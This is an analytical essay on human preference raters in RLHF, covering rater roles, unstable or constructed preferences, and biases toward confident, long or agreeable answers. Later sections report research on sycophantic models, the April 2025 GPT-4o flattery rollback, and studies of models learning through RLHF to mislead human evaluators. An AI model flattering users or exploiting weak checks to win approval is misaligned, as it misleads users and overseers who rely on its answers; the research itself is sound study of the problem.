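His main evidence about InstructGPT is the line "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers". He presents this as OpenAI's description of the pipeline's purpose. In the paper, it is the second of four caveats about whose preferences shaped the model. The others concern the raters, the customers who supplied the prompts, and the fact that those customers don't represent everyone the model affects. Ouyang and colleagues then say they don't claim any of these groups is the right source of preferences. Elsewhere they say they aim for a model that follows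 *users'* intentions, and they told raters to infer what the user wanted.

The screening supports Coyne's reading better than the quotation does, since a developer who hires people for agreeing with its researchers is treating the researchers' answers as correct. But this could also be a nested case, in which the researchers wanted raters who would report what users wanted and used their own answers as a rough answer key. By Coyne's rule, such a pipeline should select raters for understanding users, and the researchers' rankings could be wrong about what users meant because the researchers were not the users. So the screening can still be criticized even if OpenAI never intended raters to reproduce its opinions.

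In discussing Anthropic, Coyne relies on the sentence about letting raters interpret the terms as they see fit. In the first half of that sentence, Bai and colleagues say their goal was to test training techniques, not to define helpfulness and harmlessness. Later in the paper, they write that they avoided the question of how deployed models *should* behave, and that researchers alone shouldn't answer it. Someone testing a technique may need labels without having a view about the standing of the people who supply them.

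There is some support for the evidence reading, however. Bai and colleagues hoped to benefit from "the wisdom of the crowd" and chose raters whom they expected to have good judgement, which suggests that they saw raters as sources of information. So the classification is a reasonable reconstruction of what would justify the pipeline, but a weaker guide to what its designers had in mind.

Coyne's other examples vary in the same way. He quotes an earlier OpenAI paper on summarisation (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) that defines its target as summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", which is extension almost by definition. His case that raters have authority in jury learning is much weaker. This method, from Gordon and colleagues (2022), predicts how each rater would label an item and lets the practitioner choose which groups' predicted labels count, and in what proportions.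 A practitioner who picks the jury for each case keeps much of the authority.

### Self-defeat, fragmentation and misattribution

Coyne names three failures that result from confusing the roles, and none of them requires knowing what a developer privately intended.

*Self-defeat* occurs when parts of a pipeline work against each other. If a company wants to know whether the community finds the joke offensive, but removes raters who disagree with its staff, it will partly measure its staff's opinion.

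Coyne finds minor cases in both of the 2022 pipelines. He thinks InstructGPT's tests of sensitivity belong to evidence and so conflict with extension. He is only partly right, because the flagging test scored candidates against the researchers' own labels, which suits extension. Only the question about which groups' sensitivities a candidate could recognise seems not to fit. Coyne makes a stronger point about Anthropic, where researchers discussed hard cases with raters and so diluted the raters' independent judgement, though he concedes that this may have been necessary to run the project. Developers also have the most to learn from independent opinions on hard cases.

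*Fragmentation* occurs when vague guidelines leave raters to choose their own role. For example, 30 raters might see only the question "Is this joke offensive?" Ten consider what a cautious company would say, and all answer yes. Another ten estimate what most people would say, and all answer no. The last ten give their own reactions and split evenly. The total of 15 to 15 looks like an evenly divided public, though only ten raters gave their own reactions.

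Coyne believes that most guidelines in the literature have this problem, and that it may partly explain low agreement among raters. He cites OpenAI's request for helpful, truthful and harmless outputs. OpenAI's detailed guidelines support him more than that short phrase, because they direct raters to consider the user's intention, likely harm to the people affected, and what the raters themselves would rather receive. All 19 raters who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they should do. That counts against widespread confusion, but raters can all be sure of the task and still understand it differently. It would be better to ask raters whose view they were trying to give, and compare their answers with their labels.

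*Misattribution* occurs when a developer's public account of its raters doesn't match how it uses them. For example, a company might announce that a panel of ordinary people decides what its model may joke about, but choose panelists who agree with company policy. If the model then causes harm, the panel will seem partly to blame, although the company kept control. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", other philosophers' term for hiding one's responsibility behind a technology. OpenAI avoided misattribution with InstructGPT by saying openly that its own researchers' preferences had shaped the data.

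### Separate pipelines for separate qualities

Coyne recommends that developers divide the rating task into separate qualities instead of looking for one role that suits every question. Each quality would have its own pipeline, with its own raters, guidelines and method of combining answers.

The choice of role depends mainly on what would make an answer correct. Coyne recommends treating raters' judgements as evidence about facts for questions such as whether a medication dose is accurate, and as evidence about the community for questions about offensiveness. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no standard settles the matter, he thinks either extension or authority can be appropriate. A company's interest in its own product favours extension for matters of style, such as whether the model sounds excited or neutral. Extension also keeps responsibility clearly with the developer.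 Calls for democratic control favour authority on politically controversial questions, including whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. Who won is a matter of fact, but Coyne's concern is who should decide whether the model states that fact or refuses to answer.

Under this scheme, the joke would go to several groups. People who know the dialect would say whether the word is a slur, and a sample of the community would report whether the joke offends them. The developer's own raters would judge whether the humour suits the product. If the joke were about an election, a representative body might decide whether the model should make such jokes at all.

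Separating the questions would prevent some obvious mistakes. Anthropic's raters often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, and the researchers hadn't expected them to do much fact-checking. General raters can report what they like even when they can't reliably judge accuracy, and a single label mixes preference with accuracy. Coyne also cites Ivison and colleagues (2024), who found that training on ratings of separate aspects works better than training on one overall rating. That supports asking separate questions, but it doesn't show that the questions need different raters in different roles.

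Anthropic had already separated the two qualities in its data by collecting helpfulness and harmlessness labels in different tasks. Reward models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other, so Anthropic trained on a mixture. Larger reward models learned both qualities and were less sensitive to the proportions. The balance still affected the finished assistant, and Bai and colleagues report that by adjusting it they could produce models that avoided nearly every sensitive topic or models that almost always engaged.

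In *Constitutional AI*, published later in 2022, Anthropic trained its initial models on human labels for helpfulness only, while a model applying written principles produced the harmlessness labels. The two qualities then had different judges as well as different questions. In Coyne's terms, the developer extends its own views by choosing the principles, and the model provides a kind of evidence about how people use the words in them.

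Somebody still has to decide how much each quality counts. Suppose one reward model scores helpfulness and another scores inoffensiveness. The joke gets 2 for helpfulness and −1 for inoffensiveness, and a polite refusal gets 0 and 1. With the same raters' answers, the joke wins by 0.8 to 0.4 if helpfulness has 60% of the weight, and the refusal wins by 0.6 to 0.2 if helpfulness has 40%.

Giving both qualities equal weight wouldn't be neutral either. In the Bradley–Terry model, a large gap between two scores shows that raters choose consistently, but it doesn't measure how much the difference matters. If nearly all raters noticed that one joke was slightly ruder than another, the gap would be large even though the difference was trivial.

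Coyne acknowledges that his proposal leaves the weighting unresolved. He replies that any pipeline with a single reward already contains some weighting, even if nobody chose it, and that his framework applies here too, because developers can ask whether extension, evidence or authority should settle conflicts between qualities. His first point is right, and making the weighting explicit is an improvement. The second doesn't settle the weights, because developers still have to decide which of the three should determine them. If the weights are a matter for authority, a representative pool has to set them, and one general answer about helpfulness and harm won't be enough. OpenAI's guidelines, for example, made the trade-off depend on how much more helpful an output was and how high the stakes were.

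In both 2022 projects the developer controlled the balance, OpenAI by ranking the criteria in its guidelines and Anthropic by mixing its data. A developer that keeps this control can let a representative pool make the final judgement of offensiveness but give offensiveness only 5% of the weight, in which case the model would still tell the joke with the scores above.

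## Whether raters hold the preferences they report

Extension, evidence and authority all depend on the rater having a view. If she has none, her label still looks like any other. Survey researchers encountered this problem decades before anyone trained a language model, and they named several versions of it and developed tests for them.

### Answers without opinions

Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, examined how Americans answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people changed sides between interviews. Converse suggested that some respondents had real, stable opinions, while others had none and picked an answer more or less at random because an interviewer had asked. Researchers call these random answers non-attitudes.

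In Converse's model, only people without opinions change sides, and they answer at random. If so, the 1958 answers of people who switched between 1956 and 1958 should not predict their 1960 answers. On a question about the government's role in electric power and housing, the correlations were almost exactly as predicted. The fit was looser on other questions, probably because a few people had really changed their minds.

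Suppose that 100 raters compare two polite replies to "Hello". Forty have a real preference and 60 choose at random. When they see the pair again, about 30 of the random choosers will switch. The other 70 raters will repeat their earlier choice, about 30 of them by chance. With two options, the share of raters without a preference can be as much as twice the share who switch.

Political scientists still dispute how much of the instability in people's answers reflects a lack of opinions, since a vague question can also make people with real views change their answers. Some early pollsters tried to avoid non-attitudes by first asking whether people had thought much about an issue. Adding a "don't know" option, which many rating interfaces lack, can also greatly change the distribution of answers.

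### Preferences that form during the task

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question, based on what the question brings to mind. In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic reported that people often chose a gamble with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second. Slovic argued in a 1995 review that people often have no complete ranking of the options before they are asked, and that they build an answer from the considerations that seem relevant.

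The same thing could happen in rating work. A rater might choose a brief answer over a detailed one when she sees them side by side, but score the detailed one higher when she sees each alone. If one developer collected her comparisons and another collected her scores, they would train their models towards different answers.

The political scientist John Zaller described political opinions in a similar way in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. He argued that people hold a mixture of considerations, often conflicting, and answer questions based on the ones that come to mind. Zaller (2012) credited the book's key ideas, including these "top-of-the-head attitudes", to older research.

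Suppose a rater compares two replies to a question about abortion, one that declines to give an opinion and one that takes a side. Suppose also that three-quarters of the considerations that might occur to her favour the neutral reply, and that she decides each time by whichever one comes to mind. She will choose the neutral reply 75% of the time, and if she judges the pair twice, her choices will match only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

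Raters who each choose the neutral reply 75% of the time would repeat 62.5% of their choices. So would a pool in which a quarter of raters have firm preferences and the rest choose at random. A third rating can distinguish the two cases. Among raters whose first two choices differed, those choosing at random will split evenly on the third, while those who lean towards the neutral reply will choose it 75% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a lean can be defensible, but random choices give a reward model no preference to learn.

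### The same word with different meanings

A question has measurement invariance if it means the same thing to different groups of respondents. Suppose one group of raters takes "harmful" to mean likely to cause injury, and another takes it to mean indecent. The first gives a crude joke a harm score of 10 and the second gives it 70. The two groups may agree that the joke is indecent and will injure nobody, in which case the average of 40 describes neither group's view.

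Consistency checks miss this, just as they miss steady differences over what "helpful" means, so psychologists use differential item functioning analysis instead. They compare people from different groups who answer most items similarly, and look for items on which the groups still differ. This can show that an item works differently for two groups but not why, so researchers may also have to ask raters how they understood it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a personalised model may be appropriate if people differ in their values, but that the developer should improve the question if people are only interpreting it differently.

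The table sets out the tests that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, along with the main limits of each.

| Test | What the developer does | What it can reveal | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Shows a rater the same item later | Non-attitudes | Weak preferences also produce switches |
| Rewording | Asks for the same judgement in different words | Constructed preferences | The two wordings may not be equivalent |
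| Order | Swaps the positions of the outputs | Choices that depend on position | It finds only effects of position |
| Related items | Compares a rater's answers on items about one value | Lack of a coherent position | The items may really differ |
| Group analysis and interviews | Compares how groups respond and asks raters what they meant | Different readings of the question | It needs details about raters and more of their time |

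### One reply, two scores

Ghafouri and colleagues tried some of these tests on existing data in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. In the abstract in the conference listing, they say only that the assumption of genuine preferences "warrants systematic examination", but in the full paper they claim that raters' responses often don't reflect such preferences.

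One of the researchers' sources was PRISM, in which raters scored models' replies from 1 to 100. The researchers looked for pairs of prompts from the same rater with a similarity of at least 0.9. They measured similarity by comparing a language model's numerical representations of the prompts, with identical prompts scoring 1. They called a pair inconsistent if the rater's two scores differed by 15 points or more, and they report that 136 of 683 pairs (about 20%) were inconsistent.

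This figure is hard to interpret because the similarity threshold applied only to the prompts. In 135 of the 136 pairs the prompts were identical, but only 65 of those pairs also had practically identical replies. In the other pairs, the rater may have scored two different answers differently, as they should. The count also depends heavily on which pairs are included. An appendix lists 43,933 pairs at the same threshold and classes 55% of them as inconsistent.

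The cleanest evidence comes from 44 pairs in which the prompt, reply and model were all the same. The two scores in each pair differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average gap of 35. For example, a model answered "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and one rater scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 pairs (57%) as non-attitudes because they could think of no plausible preference that would explain the scores. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences. For example, one rater gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a person could see as balanced or evasive. In four pairs, the rater seemed confused about the task. One of these involved a reply that merely repeated the user's words and received 47 and 1. The last pair seemed to show a real but unsettled opinion. The rater gave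 63 and 85 to a reply that agreed with the user that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person.

Ghafouri and colleagues calculated the 57% from pairs they had already selected for inconsistency, so it isn't the share of all ratings that are non-attitudes. The 25 non-attitude pairs would be 28% of the repeated ratings if there were 88, but less than 6% if there were 440, and the total is unknown because the selection started from inconsistent pairs. The "Hello" exchange alone accounts for three pairs, because its three scores can be paired in three ways. All 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes, but the classification was partly based on the type of content.

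It also isn't clear that raters gave these ratings on separate occasions, as Ghafouri and colleagues assume. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) explain in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that, after the opening turn, raters scored two replies from the same model to the same message. If the message was a simple greeting, the two replies could easily be identical. Scoring them far apart would be odd, but it wouldn't show that the rater's opinion had changed over time. Raters also saw only a slider, not the number it recorded, which might explain a gap of 15 points but not the gap between 10 and 100.

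### Two requests that look alike

The other source was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset about how harmful people think requests to AI systems are. It had 100 people from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants, rate the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A question about the weather was the example for 0, and one about trafficking children was the example for 100. Raters placed everything else according to their own values.

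A language model wrote 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, ranging from benign to plainly harmful. An algorithm then picked 150 of these prompts, most of them borderline, with no more than two from any one request.

These raters were not answering at random. Average ratings rose with the intended level of harm (correlation 0.59). Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved crime or danger to children, explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. Raters' backgrounds and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% when Li and colleagues included interactions among the traits. Adapting safety models to individual raters also improved predictions of their scores. Some of that improvement may come from habits such as using only the top of the scale, but pure non-attitudes wouldn't produce all these patterns.

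Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues lowered their similarity threshold to 0.7. That gave them seven pairs of similar prompts and 673 pairs of ratings. In 240 of the rating pairs (36%), the rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points.

Many of those differences were reasonable. By Ghafouri and colleagues' own assessment, four of the seven pairs contained one prompt that was more harmful than the other. In one, the milder prompt asked how a school records grades, and the other asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. In the appendix, a rater who scores the worse prompt more than 15 points higher counts as consistent. There were 106 such cases, and all of them must also be among the 240 that the main count treats as inconsistent. (The main text defines the categories differently, but its definition would put 255 differences in the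 range from 16 to 30 points, which is more than the 240 differences of 15 points or more that the paper reports.)

The three remaining pairs, which Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, are a better test. Raters' two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater saw two requests for ways to manipulate a nuclear reactor while overriding its safety systems, and scored one 100 and the other 0.

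The reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65, so the wording seems to have moved raters in the same direction. But one prompt was about rapidly increasing reactivity and the other about maximising power output, and a reasonable person could find the first more alarming. Two questions about reverse-engineering software had almost the same average, 48 and 49, yet 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart, which looks more like individual raters wavering than a shared reaction to wording.

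One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and PluriHarms often contains two versions of a request that are designed to differ in harm. Three pairs can show that some people judge similar requests very differently, but not how common this is. Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, but this adds little. They report that average ratings moved by 17.7 points between wordings, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that only about 13% of participants (two people) moved by 15 points or more.

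### Whether steadier raters are harsher

If inconsistent ratings were just noise, they would be easier to live with. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they also push harm ratings in one direction. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes and calculated this ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme ÷ expected variance of a random group of the same size from all her scores

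A ratio below 1 means a rater scores prompts on one theme more alike than prompts chosen at random. Most raters averaged below 1. Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than those above it. The correlation between a rater's ratio and her average harm score was −0.65.

But the ratio doesn't measure whether a rater changes her mind. Suppose a theme contains five prompts that run from harmless to dangerous. One rater scores all five at 90 because the topic alarms him. Another gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The first rater's ratio is 0. The second's may be near 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign of weak or absent preferences, even if she would give the same scores next week. In this example the harsher rater looks steadier only because he draws fewer distinctions. PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts at different levels of harm,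 so its raters have many distinctions to draw.

The top of the scale could also contribute, because a rater whose scores crowd towards 100 has little room to vary. Dividing by each rater's own baseline corrects for this if the crowding is even across themes, but it may not be. Suppose a lenient rater gives 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 in a serious theme and 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 in a mild one. A harsher rater adds 30 to every score but can't go above 100, so he gives 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100 in the serious theme. His ratio there is 0.17 and the lenient rater's is 0.38, although their views differ only by the 30 points. In the mild theme his ratio is 0.53 and hers is again 0.38, so their averages across the two themes are close. Whether the effects cancel in the real data depends on how the scores are distributed, and the appendices don't include a test for this.

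The paper's abstract also overstates the results. It claims that filtering out inconsistent raters shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but that is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the pool. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues also claim in their abstract that filtering flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In the simulation behind this figure, they repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50 for harm. The verdict changed on 17 of 150 prompts (11%) when they drew only from the steadier half of raters, and on 11 prompts (7%) when they drew only from the less steady half. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150, although no developer could apply both filters at once. Removing a random half of the raters would also flip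 some verdicts, particularly with so many borderline prompts, but the appendix doesn't include that comparison.

Nobody trained a reward model on the filtered ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the effect on reward models as an open question.

### More direct tests of stability

A simpler approach is to ask the same people again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember facts about their users, ten raters compared the same replies again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" choices to test models.

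Raters seem more consistent when the criterion is clear. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had raters score the similarity of two replies on a five-point scale, then later showed them some pairs again in reverse order. They gave exactly the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Both tests were small, and this one measured similarity rather than preference. Still, the results fit the expectation that people are reliable when differences are large and questions are well defined, and much less reliable on close calls.

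In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had fifty raters choose between two replies and then explain their choices. Four times per rater, the explanation page showed the reply the rater had rejected, labeled as the one they had chosen. Raters failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps. One rater chose a reply about the association between Lucifer and Venus, then praised the accuracy of the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet.

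Wu concludes that raters construct preferences during the task, but the experiment is better evidence about their explanations than about their choices. The page didn't show the two replies together again, so raters had to remember which they had picked. Some gave reasons that fitted their original choice without noticing the swap. A normal rating interface also stores the original choice, so 91% isn't an error rate for preference labels. But the result is a good reason not to treat a rater's written explanation as proof of a firm preference.

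### Whether the errors average out

Defenders of current practice can argue that ratings with no real preference behind them cancel out in large datasets, and this is largely right if those ratings are random. Suppose 73% of raters with a view prefer A to B, which corresponds to a gap of 1 between the scores in the Bradley–Terry model. If 40% of all ratings are coin tosses, about 64% of the recorded choices will favour A and the gap will shrink to 0.57. A still wins, and more data will make that clearer. But if raters answer contested questions at random more often than easy ones, the gaps on contested questions will shrink more, and the reward model will give those questions less weight than raters with real views would.

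Ghafouri and colleagues reply that some inconsistencies depend on the conditions of the task and so aren't random. If a layout or wording pushes most raters the same way, collecting more ratings only gives a more precise estimate of the distorted answer. Developers can randomise position, which turns a systematic bias into noise. Wording is harder to deal with because nobody has a list of all the neutral ways to ask a question.

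Wu flipped some of the labels in Anthropic's data and trained reward models on the result to test how much damage wrong labels do. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected outputs halved at about 16% wrong labels for a small model and about 33% for a larger one. At 10% wrong labels, the reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer tracking accuracy would probably miss the problem.

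Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping those on the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. This is worrying because raters waver most on close calls. But Wu flipped every label in the chosen group, and raters choosing at random would get only about half of them wrong, so the experiment exaggerates the effect of ordinary wavering.

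Others argue that better statistical models can handle the problem, for instance by estimating how noisy each rater and item is. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist but say that different failures need different treatment. For example, a developer should discard a non-attitude but might keep a constructed preference as weak evidence. They add that ordinary noise models can't easily represent a bias towards leniency, though their evidence for that bias is weak. They argue more persuasively that a single rating under a single set of conditions can't show whether the rater had a preference. A richer model could include a category for people who choose at random, but identifying them would require repeated ratings or some other evidence about each rater.

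A more ordinary explanation is that raters get bored. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, and that they vary with content and wording. But attention checks catch people who aren't reading at all. Raters can pass them and still score carelessly late in a session, especially on items like "Hello". Careless scores and non-attitudes are equally uninformative for training, but shorter sessions might fix carelessness and wouldn't help where raters have no opinion to report.

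Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that checking raters' consistency by repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 rating project would cost $250. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. With 20 repeats, a rater who truly makes the same choice 80% of the time could easily score between about 62% and 98%, so the test can identify raters who click at random but can't rank the careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend an "unsure" button, and advise developers not to penalise raters for using it.

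## Whether raters' preferences track the intended value

A rater who answers consistently may still be choosing for the wrong reason. Suppose a user writes that antibiotics cure flu and asks how long to take them. One answer agrees and suggests a five-day course, while the other explains that antibiotics don't work on viruses. A rater asked which is more helpful might choose the answer that agrees because she likes its friendly, confident tone. A second rater might choose it because he also believes that antibiotics cure flu. A third might know that the correction is right but still choose the answer that agrees, because she thinks chatbots are too bad at medicine to contradict anyone.

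All three produce the same label, but a developer would have to respond to each differently. Medical training would help the second rater but might not help the other two.

### Confidence and length

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone affects ratings. Language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and some of the models had hidden instructions to write authoritatively or to write cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. One group of raters scored the overall quality of the outputs, another marked specific errors, and a third scored assertiveness.

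Across 1,500 outputs, assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. A confident tone may be justified in a good answer, so this correlation alone doesn't show that tone swayed raters. The researchers therefore checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Raters missed factual errors that the researchers caught, and missed more of them in assertive outputs. Raters also reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased, but only a large bias would reverse the direction of that result.

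In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues compared overall scores with errors that a separate group had marked. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The people giving overall scores either didn't notice the factual errors or gave them little weight.

Length can mislead in a similar way. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues. They used a reward model built from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, to train another model, which learned to write long answers of lower quality.

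### Agreement with the user

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it flatters users or tells them what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause in Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and then estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices with the others held constant.

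No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest influences, though not always the strongest. Raters also favoured truthful answers, so a model could do well by telling the truth unless it was unwelcome, and then agreeing with the user.

But Sharma and colleagues' feature didn't distinguish between agreeing with a user who is right, which isn't a fault, and agreeing with one who is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a language model grader that first judges whether the user's claim is valid. The grader matched human labels about 92% of the time. They applied it to three datasets: HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public data, in which paid raters chose as if they had written the requests themselves; Chatbot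 Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers; and Community Alignment, in which people in five countries compare four answers written to reflect different values.

The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
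|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. When they differed, raters preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. That fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment reasonably well, but not Chatbot Arena, where the preference was stronger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones and rose from 7.8 points in low-stakes conversations to 16.3 in high-stakes ones. The margins are also raw differences, so some of the more agreeable answers may have won because they were clearer or longer.

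Even where labels reward agreement, they may not be the main reason finished models flatter people. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open model families, using three tests. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

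This is good evidence that preference training isn't the only cause, but weaker evidence about human raters. Yang and colleagues needed models with open training data, and Lambert reports that no open model comes with fully open human preference data, so many of the preference labels used to train these models probably came from other models. The example answers may also have come from chatbots already trained on human preferences, so raters' tastes could have entered when the models were trained on those answers. That wouldn't explain why the models scored high on two of the three tests before they were trained on any example answers.

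### Listing what a dataset rewards

Researchers can test whether raters favor confidence or agreement only if they first suspect it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds the features raters respond to without researchers having to specify them in advance.

The method first converts each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks such a representation into separate features, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using about four per pair. A language model then reads five pairs in which a given feature is strong and describes how the answers differ, for instance "uses emojis". Another model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the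 description doesn't fit. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

The features achieved about two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance in predicting raters' choices. Movva and colleagues claim only that the features correlate with those choices, not that they caused them, but a reward model can learn a correlation as easily as a causal relationship.

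Some of the larger effects appear below, as changes in percentage points. LMArena is the newer name for Chatbot Arena.

| Dataset | Raised the chance of being chosen | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions (+7) | Expressing uncertainty or deflecting (−14); going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | Substantive information about abortion (+11); a neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give personal opinions on controversial topics (−14); asserting definite opinions (−8) |
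| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice about mindset (+17); optimism without criticism (+12) | Emphasising sustainability (−34) |

Movva and colleagues also studied Reddit, where users vote on one another's comments. Those users preferred anecdotes or encouragement to practical guidance (+10), and definite answers to qualified ones (+8). Responses with flippant jokes did better on Reddit and LMArena but worse in HH-RLHF. Many developers mix these datasets, which trains their models on contradictory preferences.

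Raters' dislike of uncertainty in HH-RLHF is a likely source of overconfidence. They may reasonably have wanted an answer where one was available, but a reward model could learn to penalise any admission of doubt.

The result on sustainability shows that a reward model can go wrong even when raters choose well. Raters tended to prefer responses that didn't bring up sustainability, but Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the topic generally had nothing to do with what the user had asked. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because about 75% of Community Alignment's raters describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Raters were right to prefer the relevant answer, but a reward model trained on their choices might also penalize sustainability where it is relevant, such as in a conversation about power stations.

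Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, because embeddings are unlikely to represent correctness. So their method can detect a preference for definite answers but can't show how often the definite answer was false.

Preference labels also can't reveal a preference on any feature that doesn't vary within pairs. If both answers always reflect secular values, for example, no number of labels will show whether raters prefer secular or traditional ones. This limits what one can conclude from *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), an earlier audit in which five researchers assigned 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF to seven groups of values. After discussion and practice, they agreed closely on a shared set of 200 texts (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). Information seeking accounted for 37% of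 the texts, wisdom or knowledge for 31%, empathy and helpfulness for 6%, and justice and human or animal rights for 3%.

Obi and colleagues describe these as the values embedded in the dataset, but they audited chosen and rejected answers together. If both answers to a request for a recipe count as information seeking, the rater's choice between them doesn't show that she values information above justice. The audit is better evidence of what the conversations were about. Their topics still matter, because a reward model trained on so few examples involving justice has little basis for scoring answers when a user asks about it.

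### Approval from people nobody pays

Raters can reward the wrong things even when no company pays or instructs them. LMArena's voters ask their own questions, earn nothing for voting and follow no company's guidelines, yet three of the five strongest preferences that Movva and colleagues found among them were potentially unsafe. Voters tended to reject answers that correctly refused toxic requests, often in favour of answers that complied. Their votes can therefore be a valid measure of what they like while still being a poor measure of harmlessness.

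OpenAI had a related problem with a much larger group of people in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

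Removing pay and guidelines doesn't by itself make approval a valid measure of helpfulness. The users in this case were judging answers to their own questions and had no employer to please, but a user who enjoys being praised by the model can sincerely give that praise a thumbs-up. A paid rater reading someone else's conversation doesn't have that reason to like it, so relying on users instead may remove a safeguard.

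### Errors that raters can't see

A rater who wants only the truth can still reward a falsehood that she doesn't recognise. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 misconceptions. For each, they paired an answer that agreed with the misconception with one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. To make the false answers persuasive, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five raters judged each pair without internet access. No rater was the user who supposedly held the belief, so they had no reason to feel flattered by the false answer.

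Raters usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2, trained partly on human labels, scored the false answer higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. When the truthful answer was a correction without an explanation, the reward model scored the false answer higher for 95% of all misconceptions.

Wen and colleagues asked whether training against such rewards makes the problem worse. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Both tasks have independent answer keys, so they could compare people's approval with correctness before and after RLHF. They trained the question-answering model once against a reward model built for the task and once against one based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they simulated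 a hurried human check by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

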